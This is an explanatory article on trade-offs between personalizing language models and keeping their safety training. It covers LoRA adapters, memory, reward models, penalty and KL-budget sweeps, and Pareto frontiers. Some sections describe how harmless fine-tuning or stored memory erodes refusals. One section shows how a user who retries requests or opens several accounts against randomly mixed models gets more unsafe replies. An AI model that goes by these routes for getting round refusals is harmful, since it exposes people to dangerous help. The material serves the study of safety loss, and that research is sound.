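# Pareto frontiers between per-user fit and retained safety

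## Fit, safety and the frontier between them

Personalization adapts a general language model to one person's tastes, habits or ideas of a good answer. The model has usually already had safety training, in which its developer taught it to refuse requests for help with harmful acts such as fraud and violence. Personalization can undo some of that training. To study this trade-off, researchers start from one safety-trained model, called the reference model, and adapt it many times, varying how closely each version must stay to the original behavior. They then plot how well each version suits the user against how much safety it retains. The Pareto frontier consists of the versions for which no other version does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

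Many of the published curves come from a related problem, fine-tuning (further training) a model on a task such as school arithmetic. The mathematics is the same, but a task usually comes with thousands of examples and an agreed right answer, whereas one person may supply a few dozen choices that nobody else would make.

### Adapting a model to one person

The lightest methods don't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The system writes a short profile of the user into the prompt, or it stores notes from earlier conversations and retrieves the few that seem relevant. In *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field, Luo, Han and colleagues (2026) write the reply as y = LLM(x, U, M), where x is the question, U a compact description of the user and M the memory of past interactions. Everyone uses the same model, and only its input differs from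 person to person.

Other methods change the weights, most often through a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. A language model consists largely of big matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers x into another. Training freezes such a matrix W, fits two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so that the output becomes Wx + BAx. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices are eight numbers wide, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W, so it is small enough to store one per user. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025), the objective is to choose the added weights that minimize the prediction error on one user's history while the main model stays fixed.

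The model then uses the fitted adapter to answer all of that user's later questions, including harmful ones. The adapter may also not start from the safety-trained model. In the method that *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) analyzes, per-user adapters are added to a model that has already gone through task training, and in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026), they start from a common adapter trained on all users. Some safety may have been lost in that earlier training, so measuring the full loss requires using the model from before that training as the reference.

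A third route uses a reward model, a network that gives each reply a numerical score. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained one for each user on pairs of replies, one of which the user had preferred. The reward model estimates the probability that the user prefers reply 1 to reply 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the user's choices as closely as possible. A developer can then train the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Dong and colleagues did not take this step or test replies.

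### Why harmless adaptation changes the answers to harmful requests

None of these methods needs harmful material to do damage. Stored memory does it by changing how the model interprets a request. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that remembers a user's hiking trips, mistakes a dangerous request for an innocent question about campfires, and answers it in detail. They call this intent legitimation. When they added harmless conversations on a single theme to the memory, unsafe replies rose mainly for requests related to that theme, which is hard to explain by longer prompts alone.

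Changes to the weights are more puzzling, because the training examples may be unrelated to the requests that the model later stops refusing. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples from general datasets, with no individual users involved. The share of harmful requests that received unsafe replies rose from near 0 to as much as 85.7 percent. They argue that the model still detects harm internally, but that fine-tuning disturbs the last layers, which turn that detection into a refusal. One piece of evidence is that starting the reply with a fixed refusal-style opening could halve the unsafe rate without changing the weights.

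Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of the drift in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. In their account, safety depends on a few directions in weight space along which small changes do great harm. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may start at right angles to those directions, but the curvature of the task's error surface bends its path toward them. Under their assumptions, the loss of safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time raises the lower bound on that loss sixteenfold.

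Both accounts concern fine-tuning on tasks or general instructions, and how far they apply to one person's adapter is an open question. There is some reason to expect milder effects, because a single user's history is usually small and LoRA seems to help most with small datasets. In fine-tuning experiments, Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduces the early collapse when data are few, but that this protection fades as data grow.

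If a reward model is trained on one user's pairs and few of them contain refusals, its scores will contain little information about when to refuse. Training a language model on those scores then does little to preserve its refusals. Dong and colleagues found that fitting reward models to individuals could lower the models' accuracy on a general safety test.

### Measuring fit and safety

Per-user fit is how well an adapted model matches one person's preferences. A simple measure is how often the model ranks two replies as the person did, tested on choices held back from the model. Guessing scores 0.5. The ceiling is probably below 1 because people contradict themselves, and Dong and colleagues think human consistency likely does not exceed 0.9.

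Retained safety is how much of the reference model's safe behavior remains after adaptation. Researchers usually measure it by giving the model a fixed set of harmful requests and having a judge, typically another language model, label each reply safe or unsafe. The literature calls the share of unsafe replies the "attack success rate", even when the test involves no attack. Subtracting this share from one gives a safety score between 0 and 1.

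A researcher can report this score as an absolute level or as a change from the reference model, and the choice affects how a result sounds. In the memory experiments of Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 14.5 percent of requests without memory and to 29.33 percent with a memory system called MemU. The absolute safety score with memory was about 0.71, and the change was a drop of 0.15 from 0.855. The published table gives the same result as a 102.3 percent increase in harmful replies. The choice doesn't affect the ranking of models that share a reference model, because computing the change subtracts the same constant from every safety score. It can affect the ranking when the reference models differ.

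### Operating points and dominance

One adapted model at one setting, plotted by its fit and its safety, is an operating point. Here are four, with invented numbers:

| Invented model | Per-user fit | Retained safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.92 |

One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. B dominates D because it has higher fit (0.68 against 0.65) and higher safety (0.94 against 0.92). Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose D. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B fits the user better and A is safer. B and C trade off in the same way, as do A and C.

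The Pareto frontier, here A, B and C, is the set of operating points that no other available point dominates. It therefore depends on which points are available. Only B dominates D, so D would be on the frontier if nobody had trained B.

Researchers usually produce such points with a sweep, running or evaluating a method at a series of values of a control parameter, such as a penalty weight. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a guide for engineering and computing students, recommends joining each method's points along its sweep and comparing the resulting frontiers, partly to address the suspicion that an author has picked one flattering setting. But a sweep may include plainly bad settings, so *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines the frontier as only the settings that remain after removing every dominated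 one.

Sweeps cost a good deal when every value needs a new training run. Eight values for each of 100 users would mean 800 adapters.

### Three frontiers that share a name

The frontier of A, B and C comes from four trained models. A second frontier consists of the best points that a given method could reach if we tried every learning rate, training length and penalty weight. A third consists of the best points that any method could reach, including methods nobody has invented yet.

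A formula keeps them apart. For any level of fit f, let S(f) be the highest safety among models whose fit is at least f. In the invented example S(0.65) is 0.94, which B supplies. Since the trained models are only some of those the method could produce, and the method is only one of those possible,

S_trained(f) ≤ S_method(f) ≤ S_best(f).

*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) uses the same kind of definition for classifiers, where the trade-off is between accuracy and equal treatment of groups. It defines the ideal curve as the least unfairness any model in a given class can achieve at each level of accuracy. It also shows how a measured curve can mislead. Poor training gave one model a worse curve. A well-trained model tested on two samples of data produced two curves, and one looked worse than the other over part of the range.

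The second problem can matter even with hundreds of test requests. Suppose that the safety scores of B and D came from 300 harmful requests, with 282 safe replies from B and 276 from D. Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions and which Taufiq and colleagues use for accuracy, gives each score a 95 percent margin of about 0.08 in either direction. The bound is cautious, and comparing the two models request by request would narrow the uncertainty, but on those numbers alone D might well be as safe as B. Noise also biases a frontier upward, because models whose scores are too high by chance are more likely to end up on it.

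Experiments show only the first frontier, but claims such as "method X preserves safety better than method Y" are about the second. The experimenter has only a lower bound for each method, and a higher lower bound for X doesn't establish that X is better. If Y's author had tried three more learning rates, Y's curve might have moved above X's.

The claim that personalization must reduce safety is about the third frontier. No finite set of experiments can establish it, and some task results count against a simple version of it. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-4B on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems. With an ordinary LoRA adapter, accuracy rose from 57.70 to 72.78 percent, while harmful replies fell from 27.01 to 8.46 percent. The adapted model therefore dominated its reference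 model, though the reference model was not very safe to begin with.

### What one score hides

An adapter whose added weights are all zero retains all of the reference model's safety but does nothing for the user. Methods that adapt only slightly approach this extreme, and they will rank highly in a table that lists only safety scores. Model A may be the safest of the four invented models simply because it adapted least.

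A real case comes from the same arithmetic experiments, again on a task and not on users. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, which alters a trained adapter where it departs too far from directions associated with safety. These are their results for Llama-8B:

| Version of Llama-8B | Accuracy on GSM8k (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 45.94 | 5.11 |
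| LoRA, most accurate | 68.46 | 6.93 |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 49.73 | 2.50 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.78 | 3.18 |

The safest SafeLoRA version produced by far the fewest harmful replies, but it gained under 4 points of accuracy, while LoRA gained more than 22. This result alone could mean that SafeLoRA is safer only because it adapts less. The version in the last row considerably weakens that explanation, since it kept nearly all of LoRA's accuracy gain with less than half as many harmful replies. It takes at least two operating points to test whether SafeLoRA is safer only because it adapts less.

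Researchers had earlier asked the same question about general abilities. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) plots what a model learned in code or mathematics against what it forgot of common-sense and science questions, with one point for each length of training. In one coding comparison, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot less. In mathematics, the two methods seemed to lie on neighboring curves, with full fine-tuning giving the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

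Adding fit and safety into one total does not solve the problem either. An equal-weight sum ranks C first among the invented models, at 1.70, but a developer who requires safety of at least 0.93 would choose B. No weighting of the two measures ranks B first, because B lies slightly below the straight line from A to C. B beats A only if a point of fit is worth at least half a point of safety, and beats C only if it is worth at most a third. Summaries of a whole frontier, such as hypervolume (the area between the frontier and a fixed worst point), need no weighting but still reduce a curve to one number.

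### What researchers vary

Three kinds of control parameter produce most of the curves. One is the weight on a training penalty, which sets the constraint strength, meaning how heavily training penalizes or restricts departures from safe behavior. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) varies such a weight, λ, to protect general knowledge. At zero the method is ordinary LoRA, and larger values reduce forgetting but also reduce or slow learning.

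Another family of methods limits how far the model's output may move from that of a reference model, as measured by KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the adapted model and the reference model give to the same reply. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the models are identical. A KL budget caps this divergence. The per-user objective in the survey by Luo and colleagues instead uses it as a penalty with weight β, which discourages movement but lets training determine the final distance.

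The remaining family of methods adjusts a model after training, through a threshold or a multiplier. SafeLoRA's threshold determines which parts of an adapter to alter, while a multiplier can shrink the whole adapter toward zero. Each new value requires another round of testing but no new training run, so sweeping these values takes by far the least compute.

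## Varying the strength of a safety constraint

Suppose a developer has two sets of training examples: replies that one user preferred, and harmful requests paired with suitable refusals. A model's loss on either set is its average prediction error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the reply in the data, so lower is better. There are two standard ways to combine the losses. The penalty form is

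minimize: user loss + λ × safety loss,

where the developer fixes the weight λ (lambda) in advance. The constraint form is

minimize: user loss, subject to: safety loss ≤ ε,

where ε (epsilon) is the highest safety loss the developer will accept. Raising λ or lowering ε increases the constraint strength.

### When λ and ε correspond

In simple problems, every ε has a matching λ. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable weight w, which is 0 in the reference model and would be 1 for a perfect fit to the user. If the user loss is (1 − w)² and the safety loss is w², penalized training ends at w = 1/(1 + λ), where the safety loss is 1/(1 + λ)². Setting λ = 1 then gives the same model as setting ε = 0.25, and λ = 9 gives the same model as ε = 0.01. The matching λ is also the rate at which the user loss would fall if the developer relaxed ε a little.

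Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that such a match exists for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, given a standard technical condition, and give an example where it fails. In the example, x ranges from 0 to π/2, the user loss is cos x, and the safety loss is sin x. With ε = 0.6, the constraint form gives x ≈ 0.64, where the user loss is 0.8. The penalty form never gives that point. Any λ below 1 gives x = π/2, where the safety loss is highest, and any λ above 1 gives x = 0, where the user loss is highest. Even a fine sweep over λ would therefore produce only two different models.

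Which case describes a language model depends on what we allow the model to be. If it can be any rule that assigns probabilities to replies, the problem is convex. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this fact to replace a search over all such rules with a search over the single number λ. But a real model can only follow the rules that some setting of its weights produces. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out that the problem is then no longer convex, so the constrained problem and its λ-weighted version are no longer guaranteed to match.

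The match between the penalty weight λ and the limit ε holds at the exact minimum of the penalized loss. Fine-tuning rarely reaches that minimum because developers usually stop once predictive performance levels off. *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) gives this as a reason why a penalty may not enforce the limit it is supposed to imply.

A developer who wants a particular ε can let λ change during training. After each step, λ rises if the safety loss is above ε and falls, though never below zero, if the loss is below ε. Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalties on a small classification task, without a language model, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the 20 fixed penalty weights they tried, which spanned six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target.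 The adaptive method came that close for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. At the target, it reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have found a suitable penalty.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits make developers more accountable. A model either meets a stated limit or doesn't, and relaxing the limit is a visible decision. Lowering λ can pass for routine tuning, so a developer could weaken safety without announcing a weaker standard. The argument is strongest when safety is a firm requirement. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties may suit softer preferences, that adaptive training can oscillate, and that a model which meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. A fixed penalty seems less objectionable for drawing a frontier than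 for picking one model to release, since the researcher wants points at many levels anyway.

### Running a sweep

First the researcher chooses the values. Since the useful size of λ is rarely known beforehand, powers of ten are a sensible start, along with λ = 0 to show what happens with no protection. The researcher then trains a separate adapter at each value, starting every time from the same reference model and keeping the user's data, the learning rate and the training length fixed. Next comes the testing of fit and safety, on user choices and harmful requests that played no part in training. The last step is to discard every dominated point. Here is a sweep with invented numbers:

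| λ | Per-user fit | Retained safety | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.93 | Keep |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | Discard: λ = 0.1 dominates it |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.97 | Keep |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.98 | Keep |

In the third row, a stronger penalty gave a less safe model. This could be due to noise in the test or an unlucky training run, and a repeat with a different random seed would help to settle that. It can also happen because training lowers losses, while the table reports scores. Exact minimization guarantees that the safety loss on the training examples won't rise as λ grows, but the share of unsafe replies to new requests still could.

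The spacing of the λ values also matters, because evenly spaced values would crowd most of the models into one end of the curve. In the one-weight example, moving λ from 0 to 1 cuts the safety loss from 1 to 0.25, while moving it from 9 to 10 changes almost nothing. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) addresses this by training models at a few weights, adding up the distances between neighboring points to estimate the length of the frontier, choosing new weights at equal fractions of that length, and repeating. This gave more even coverage than the baselines for the same training budget. The results include language models trained toward two competing rewards, but not individual users. Researchers can also sweep ε instead of λ, which lets them space the limits on safety loss directly.

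Finding one acceptable setting can take several runs, even when the researcher doesn't need the whole curve. Ramirez and colleagues reproduce an example of removing weights from a neural network in which it took seven training runs to find a penalty that came within one percentage point of the desired level.

### What theory guarantees

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct theoretical treatment of the trade-off, though it covers fine-tuning on tasks, not on individual users. It studies two kinds of constraint. A loss constraint limits the model's loss on a set of safety examples. A parameter constraint limits how far the weights may move from those of the safety-trained model, and needs no safety examples.

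For each kind, they bound two gaps. The safety gap is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any predictor could achieve on that data, and the task gap is the same difference for the task data.

Theorem 1 covers the safety gap under a loss constraint. The developer of the fine-tuned model often lacks the original safety data and uses a substitute, so the bound has to allow for the difference:

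safety gap = O(1/λ) + O(mismatch in requests) + O(mismatch in answers).

The notation O(1/λ) means at most some constant times 1/λ. Doubling λ halves that part of the bound and leaves the rest unchanged, so with poor substitute data even a very large penalty guarantees little. The theorem assumes that the model family can reproduce the desired answers and that the logarithms of its probabilities are bounded. Chen and colleagues write the second assumption as an upper limit, which all probabilities satisfy, but their proof requires a lower limit that keeps every reply's probability from being too close to zero. A long reply has a tiny probability under any model, so the constant multiplying 1/λ could be very large.

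Theorem 2 makes the same assumptions and bounds the task gap:

task gap ≤ λ × Σ p(x) × KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x).

The sum runs over inputs x that occur in both the safety data and the task data, and p(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data. If no input occurs in both, the bound is zero, and the safety penalty does not reduce task performance. This result depends heavily on the assumption about what the model can learn. The proof needs a single model that gives task answers to every task input and safe answers to every other input in the safety data. A small LoRA adapter may not be able to do this, because all inputs share the same few added weights. One user's ordinary questions will seldom coincide with harmful requests, so the theorem predicts little conflict for most people. However, it does not account for interference through shared weights, which we have most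 reason to worry about.

Theorems 3 and 4 deal with the parameter constraint. Let ε₂ be the largest allowed distance from the safety-trained weights. Theorem 3 assumes that within this distance the safety loss changes by at most L for each unit of movement, and concludes

safety gap ≤ L × ε₂ + safety gap before fine-tuning.

With L = 2 and ε₂ = 0.1, for instance, the gap can grow by at most 0.2. Theorem 4 assumes that the task loss curves only moderately near the starting weights, with curvature at most M. If g is the slope of the task loss at the start, then

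task gap ≤ task gap before fine-tuning − g²/(2M).

The proof gets this improvement from a single downhill step of length g/M. The step has to fit within the allowed distance, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. At ε₂ = 0, for example, no training can happen, yet the formula still gives a positive improvement. The real guarantee is smaller for tight constraints, which a cautious developer would use.

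All four theorems give upper bounds, which limit how bad a loss can get. Showing that fitting a task better must reduce safety would take a lower bound. The theorems also bound losses rather than harmful replies, and a change in one doesn't always mean a change in the other. A model may give less probability to the exact wording of a refusal and still refuse in other words. Its average loss may also barely change while the first few words of its refusals, which largely determine what follows, become much less likely.

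### The sweep on Llama-2-7B

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-7B. They first trained the base model on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated Orca as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the resulting model with LoRA adapters on other datasets, using a penalty on the safety loss with λ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Lowering λ improved the task loss and worsened the loss on Orca, as they expected.

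Fine-tuning on Commitpackft, a dataset of code edits, gave the smallest task gap, while fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose general instructions resemble Orca's, gave a larger one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap between the safety data and the task data. Theorem 2 defines overlap more strictly, counting only identical inputs, so the experiment supports the idea behind the theorem more than the theorem itself.

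The choice of substitute safety data mattered too. Using Orca itself preserved performance on Orca best. Two versions of Alpaca contain the same instructions but answers from different models. The version with GPT-4's answers preserved performance on Orca better than the other at every λ above zero, presumably because GPT-4 also wrote Orca's answers.

The parameter constraint, implemented as a penalty of λ times the squared distance from the starting weights, could keep the loss on Orca low, but with a larger task gap than the loss constraint. That makes sense, since a distance limit restricts every direction equally, including directions that would help the task without affecting safety. The advantage of the parameter constraint is that it works when no safety data is available.

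The sweep provides little direct evidence about safety. Orca consists of tasks such as summarizing and reasoning, and nobody sent the models a harmful request. The losses also came from training examples, not held-out ones. I read the sweep as evidence about how much of one set of instructions a model forgets while learning another.

### When a stronger penalty stops helping

Three sweeps that measured harmful replies show that increasing the penalty does not always move a model along the frontier toward more safety. None of them involved individual users.

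Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, trained models on about 27,000 pairs of replies labelled for helpfulness and safety. Their method subtracts a penalty C from the reward of any unsafe reply. They tried eight values of C from 5 to 50 on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. At low values, the model stayed helpful but became only slightly safer. C = 30 gave the best balance. From 40 upward, helpfulness fell and the extra caution no longer made the replies safer. On that description, C = 30 dominates the stronger settings.

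In theory this shouldn't happen, because the ideal model for a larger C gives unsafe replies less probability. The problem seems to come from training. C enters the loss through an exponential, which determines how strongly each pair of replies affects the weights. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, raising C from 30 to 40 multiplies the effect of a pair with one safe and one unsafe reply by around 160,000, if nothing else changes. Such pairs then far outweigh those that carry information only about helpfulness. Nguyen and colleagues had already modified the data to avoid needing huge values of C, but the problem still appeared.

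In the second sweep, a much wider range of settings seems to work. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on tasks such as classifying news stories, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data by default. They subtract the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained model to get what they call the alignment direction, then penalize weight changes at right angles to it, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Harmful replies fell as λ rose from zero, and accuracy held steady until λ passed 10. They consider any λ from 0.1 to 10 workable. At their default of λ = 1 on the news task, 4.0 percent of replies to harmful requests were unsafe, against 17.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning, and both models were 84.3 percent accurate.

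They also tried penalizing movement along the alignment direction instead. Harmful replies stayed high at every λ they tried. A very strong penalty on the wrong kind of movement may therefore do nothing for safety, so "constraint strength" means little unless we know what is being constrained. For the same reason, λ values can't be compared across methods.

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) reports the third sweep. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to judge whether film reviews are positive, again with a tenth of the data harmful. At each step, their method computes a task gradient and a safety gradient, the directions of change that would most improve each loss. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the task gradient that opposes safety, and then adds the safety gradient multiplied by a weight ρ. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 reduced unsafe replies from 4.40 to 3.40 percent and accuracy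 from 93.92 to 92.78 percent. Above ρ = 10, safety hardly improved, while accuracy kept falling.

These are small changes for a 200-fold increase in the weight. Over the whole sweep, unsafe replies fell by ten out of 1,000 requests, and misjudged reviews rose by ten out of 872. Random variation could account for either change. The method removes the conflicting part of the task gradient whatever the value of ρ, so most of the protection is probably already there at the lowest setting. Sweeping only ρ would therefore give a cluster of nearly identical points and reveal very little about the rest of the frontier.

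It is unclear how this applies to a user whose data contain nothing harmful. When Yi and colleagues used only harmless task data, the two gradients were almost at right angles, which leaves little conflict to remove. But in the theory of Springer and colleagues, starting at right angles doesn't prevent a later loss of safety.

### Points that no weighting finds

Even with perfect training, a sweep over λ can miss part of the frontier. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain geometrically why weighted sums reach all parts of a frontier only when it has the right shape. In the earlier invented example, model A has fit 0.60 and safety 0.98, B has 0.68 and 0.94, and C has 0.80 and 0.90. For any fixed weighting, combinations of fit and safety with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Maximizing that total means pushing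 the line outward, without turning it, until it touches the last available point. That point is always A or C, because B sits in a slight dent between them.

If the whole frontier curves inward, a weighted sum can select only its two ends, as *ParetoHqD* (2025) notes for models with several objectives. This happened in the cosine example. A safety constraint can also select points between the ends, so a minimum safety of 0.93 still selects B.

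Real frontiers may or may not have dents. Jiang and colleagues show that a sweep over weights reaches every frontier point in a broad class of problems, including some with a KL penalty, if the model can be any random rule for choosing replies. Part of the reason is that such a rule can be a mixture of two others, and mixtures fill dents. We can do the same with A and C by sending each request to A with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. On average the pair then has

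fit = 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.68

safety = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.948.

This matches B's fit and exceeds its safety of 0.94, so the mixture dominates B. A single trained adapter may be unable to match the mixture, in which case the dent in the frontier remains for anyone who deploys one model at a time.

### Is it acceptable to mix models at random?

For many quantities, nobody would object to using the mixture. If the aim is to reduce the total number of unsafe replies, and each harmful request arrives once, the mixture is better because it gives 52 unsafe replies per 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 60 for B. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so chance already affects whether a request gets a refusal.

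But people who want harmful help can ask again. Suppose that each model always treats the same request the same way, and that C fails on every request that A fails on. On the first try, the mixture gives an unsafe reply to 5.2 percent of harmful requests. A second try gives the user another chance of reaching C, which raises the share of requests that have received an unsafe reply to 7.1 percent. That is worse than B, which stays at 6 percent however often the user asks. With more tries, the mixture approaches C's 10 percent.

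The developer could prevent this by assigning each user permanently to A or C, but then no user would have the average fit of 0.68. Three users in five would get A, which fits poorly, and the other two would get C, the least safe model. Personalization is meant to suit each individual, so an average over users is a poor substitute. A determined user could also open several accounts, and three would give them a 78 percent chance of getting C at least once.

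*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to weighted sums because they let enough helpfulness offset a severe safety violation. Mixing allows a similar exchange between models, since A's safer replies make up for C's failures in the average. If every model a company deploys must meet a safety minimum of 0.93, C fails, and mixing it with A doesn't change that. The average also doesn't show whether C's extra unsafe replies are mild or include the worst ones.

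I think random mixing is reasonable when the harms are minor and add up, but a bad idea when an attacker needs only one success. A straight line between two operating points on a plot represents such mixtures, so it is relevant only if a developer is willing to deploy them. Without mixing, a developer who needs a fit of at least 0.70 can choose only C, which has a safety of 0.90. On the line from A to C, the safety at that fit is 0.94.

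## Limiting how far the model may move: KL budgets

Limiting how far the weights move is a crude way to control how the replies change. KL divergence, which also needs no safety examples, compares the replies themselves. For one prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over replies y from π,

where π(y|x) is the probability of reply y under the adapted model and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. If everything the adapted model tends to write is twice as likely as it was before, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

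With a LoRA adapter, this calculation needs no second model in memory because, as *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) points out, switching the adapter off restores the underlying model. However, the underlying model isn't always the original safety-trained one.

### The objective and its solution

Given a reward model for one user, the developer looks for the model that will

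maximize: average user reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The penalty weight β works like λ in the previous section. If the model can be any rule that assigns probabilities to replies, the best one for each prompt is

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where r(x,y) is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, we can rewrite the objective for one prompt as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is best when π equals π_β.

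The solution starts from the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by exp(reward/β) and rescales them to sum to 1. When β is very large, all the multipliers are close to 1 and the model barely changes. As β approaches zero, only the replies with the highest reward keep any probability. Each β gives one model, and as β falls, the average reward and the KL both rise or stay the same, which traces a curve. A developer with a KL budget picks the β at which the KL reaches that budget.

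Z(x) is a sum over every possible reply, so nobody can compute it directly for a language model. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by trial and error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids computing Z(x) by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). When a user chooses between two replies to the same prompt, only the difference in reward matters, so Z(x) cancels. The model can then learn directly from the user's choices, without a separate reward model.

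### One harmful request at four values of β

Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 1 percent of the time and otherwise refuses. The user's reward model scores compliance 2 units above refusal, so it predicts that this user would prefer compliance 88 percent of the time (σ(2) ≈ 0.88). A user could end up with such a reward model by accident, by always choosing the more direct of two answers to harmless questions.

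At β = 1 the multiplier for compliance is e² ≈ 7.39. The new probability is 0.0739 / (0.0739 + 0.99), or 6.9 percent. Other values of β give the following:

| β | Compliance | KL on this request (nats) | Added to the average KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 4.3 | 0.043 |

The last column assumes that requests like this make up 1 percent of the prompts over which the developer averages the KL. At β = 0.5 the model complies more than a third of the time, which adds only 0.01 nats to the average. Always complying would add 0.046 nats (a hundredth of log 100). A budget of 0.05 nats would therefore allow a model that never refuses these requests, provided it changed little elsewhere. If the developer instead computes the KL on the user's own history, which probably contains no harmful requests,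 compliance doesn't affect the average.

A KL budget limits how far the model moves in total, but not where it moves. In the exact solution, β is the same for every prompt, so the model moves most where differences in reward are large and the reference model gives the favored replies some probability. The formula treats refusals the same way it treats a preference for short paragraphs.

A KL budget guarantees a limit on how much safety a model can lose, but the guarantee is weaker than it looks. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) derives it from Pinsker's inequality. If the average KL over a set of prompts is at most k, the share of unsafe replies to those prompts changes by at most √(k/2). To guarantee a rise of no more than one percentage point, k would have to be 0.0002 nats, measured on harmful requests. Measuring over all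 prompts doesn't help. An average of 0.01 nats limits the change in the overall unsafe share to 7 points, but if only 1 percent of prompts are harmful and the rest get safe replies, that share can't rise by more than 1 point even if every harmful prompt gets an unsafe reply.

It also matters whether KL is measured per token (a word or piece of a word) or per reply. Latif and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. The logged KL stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but replies averaged 750 to 800 tokens, so it could amount to about 1.5 nats per reply. Pinsker's inequality needs the per-reply figure, which would limit the change to 87 points, whereas using the per-token figure would wrongly give a limit of 3. They also trained with a safety instruction in the prompt and tested without it, so,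 as they acknowledge, the training KL gave no guarantee for the test at either scale.

Measuring KL only on harmful requests removes one source of dilution, but an average can still hide a few bad cases. An average of 0.077 nats could mean that compliance rose from 1 percent to 6.9 percent on every request, or that it rose to 36 percent on one request in 13 and stayed at 1 percent on the rest. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes this argument about limits on average safety loss and proposes limiting how often large losses occur instead.

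### Picking the best of n replies

A developer can also move toward the user's preferences without any training. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Raising n moves the results further from the reference model, so n is the control parameter. The usual formula for the KL is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 16 gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats.

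Many papers used this formula as the exact value until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true KL when each reply is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat, but it can also be far too high. In their example of a model with two equally likely replies, one better than the other, the true KL can't exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

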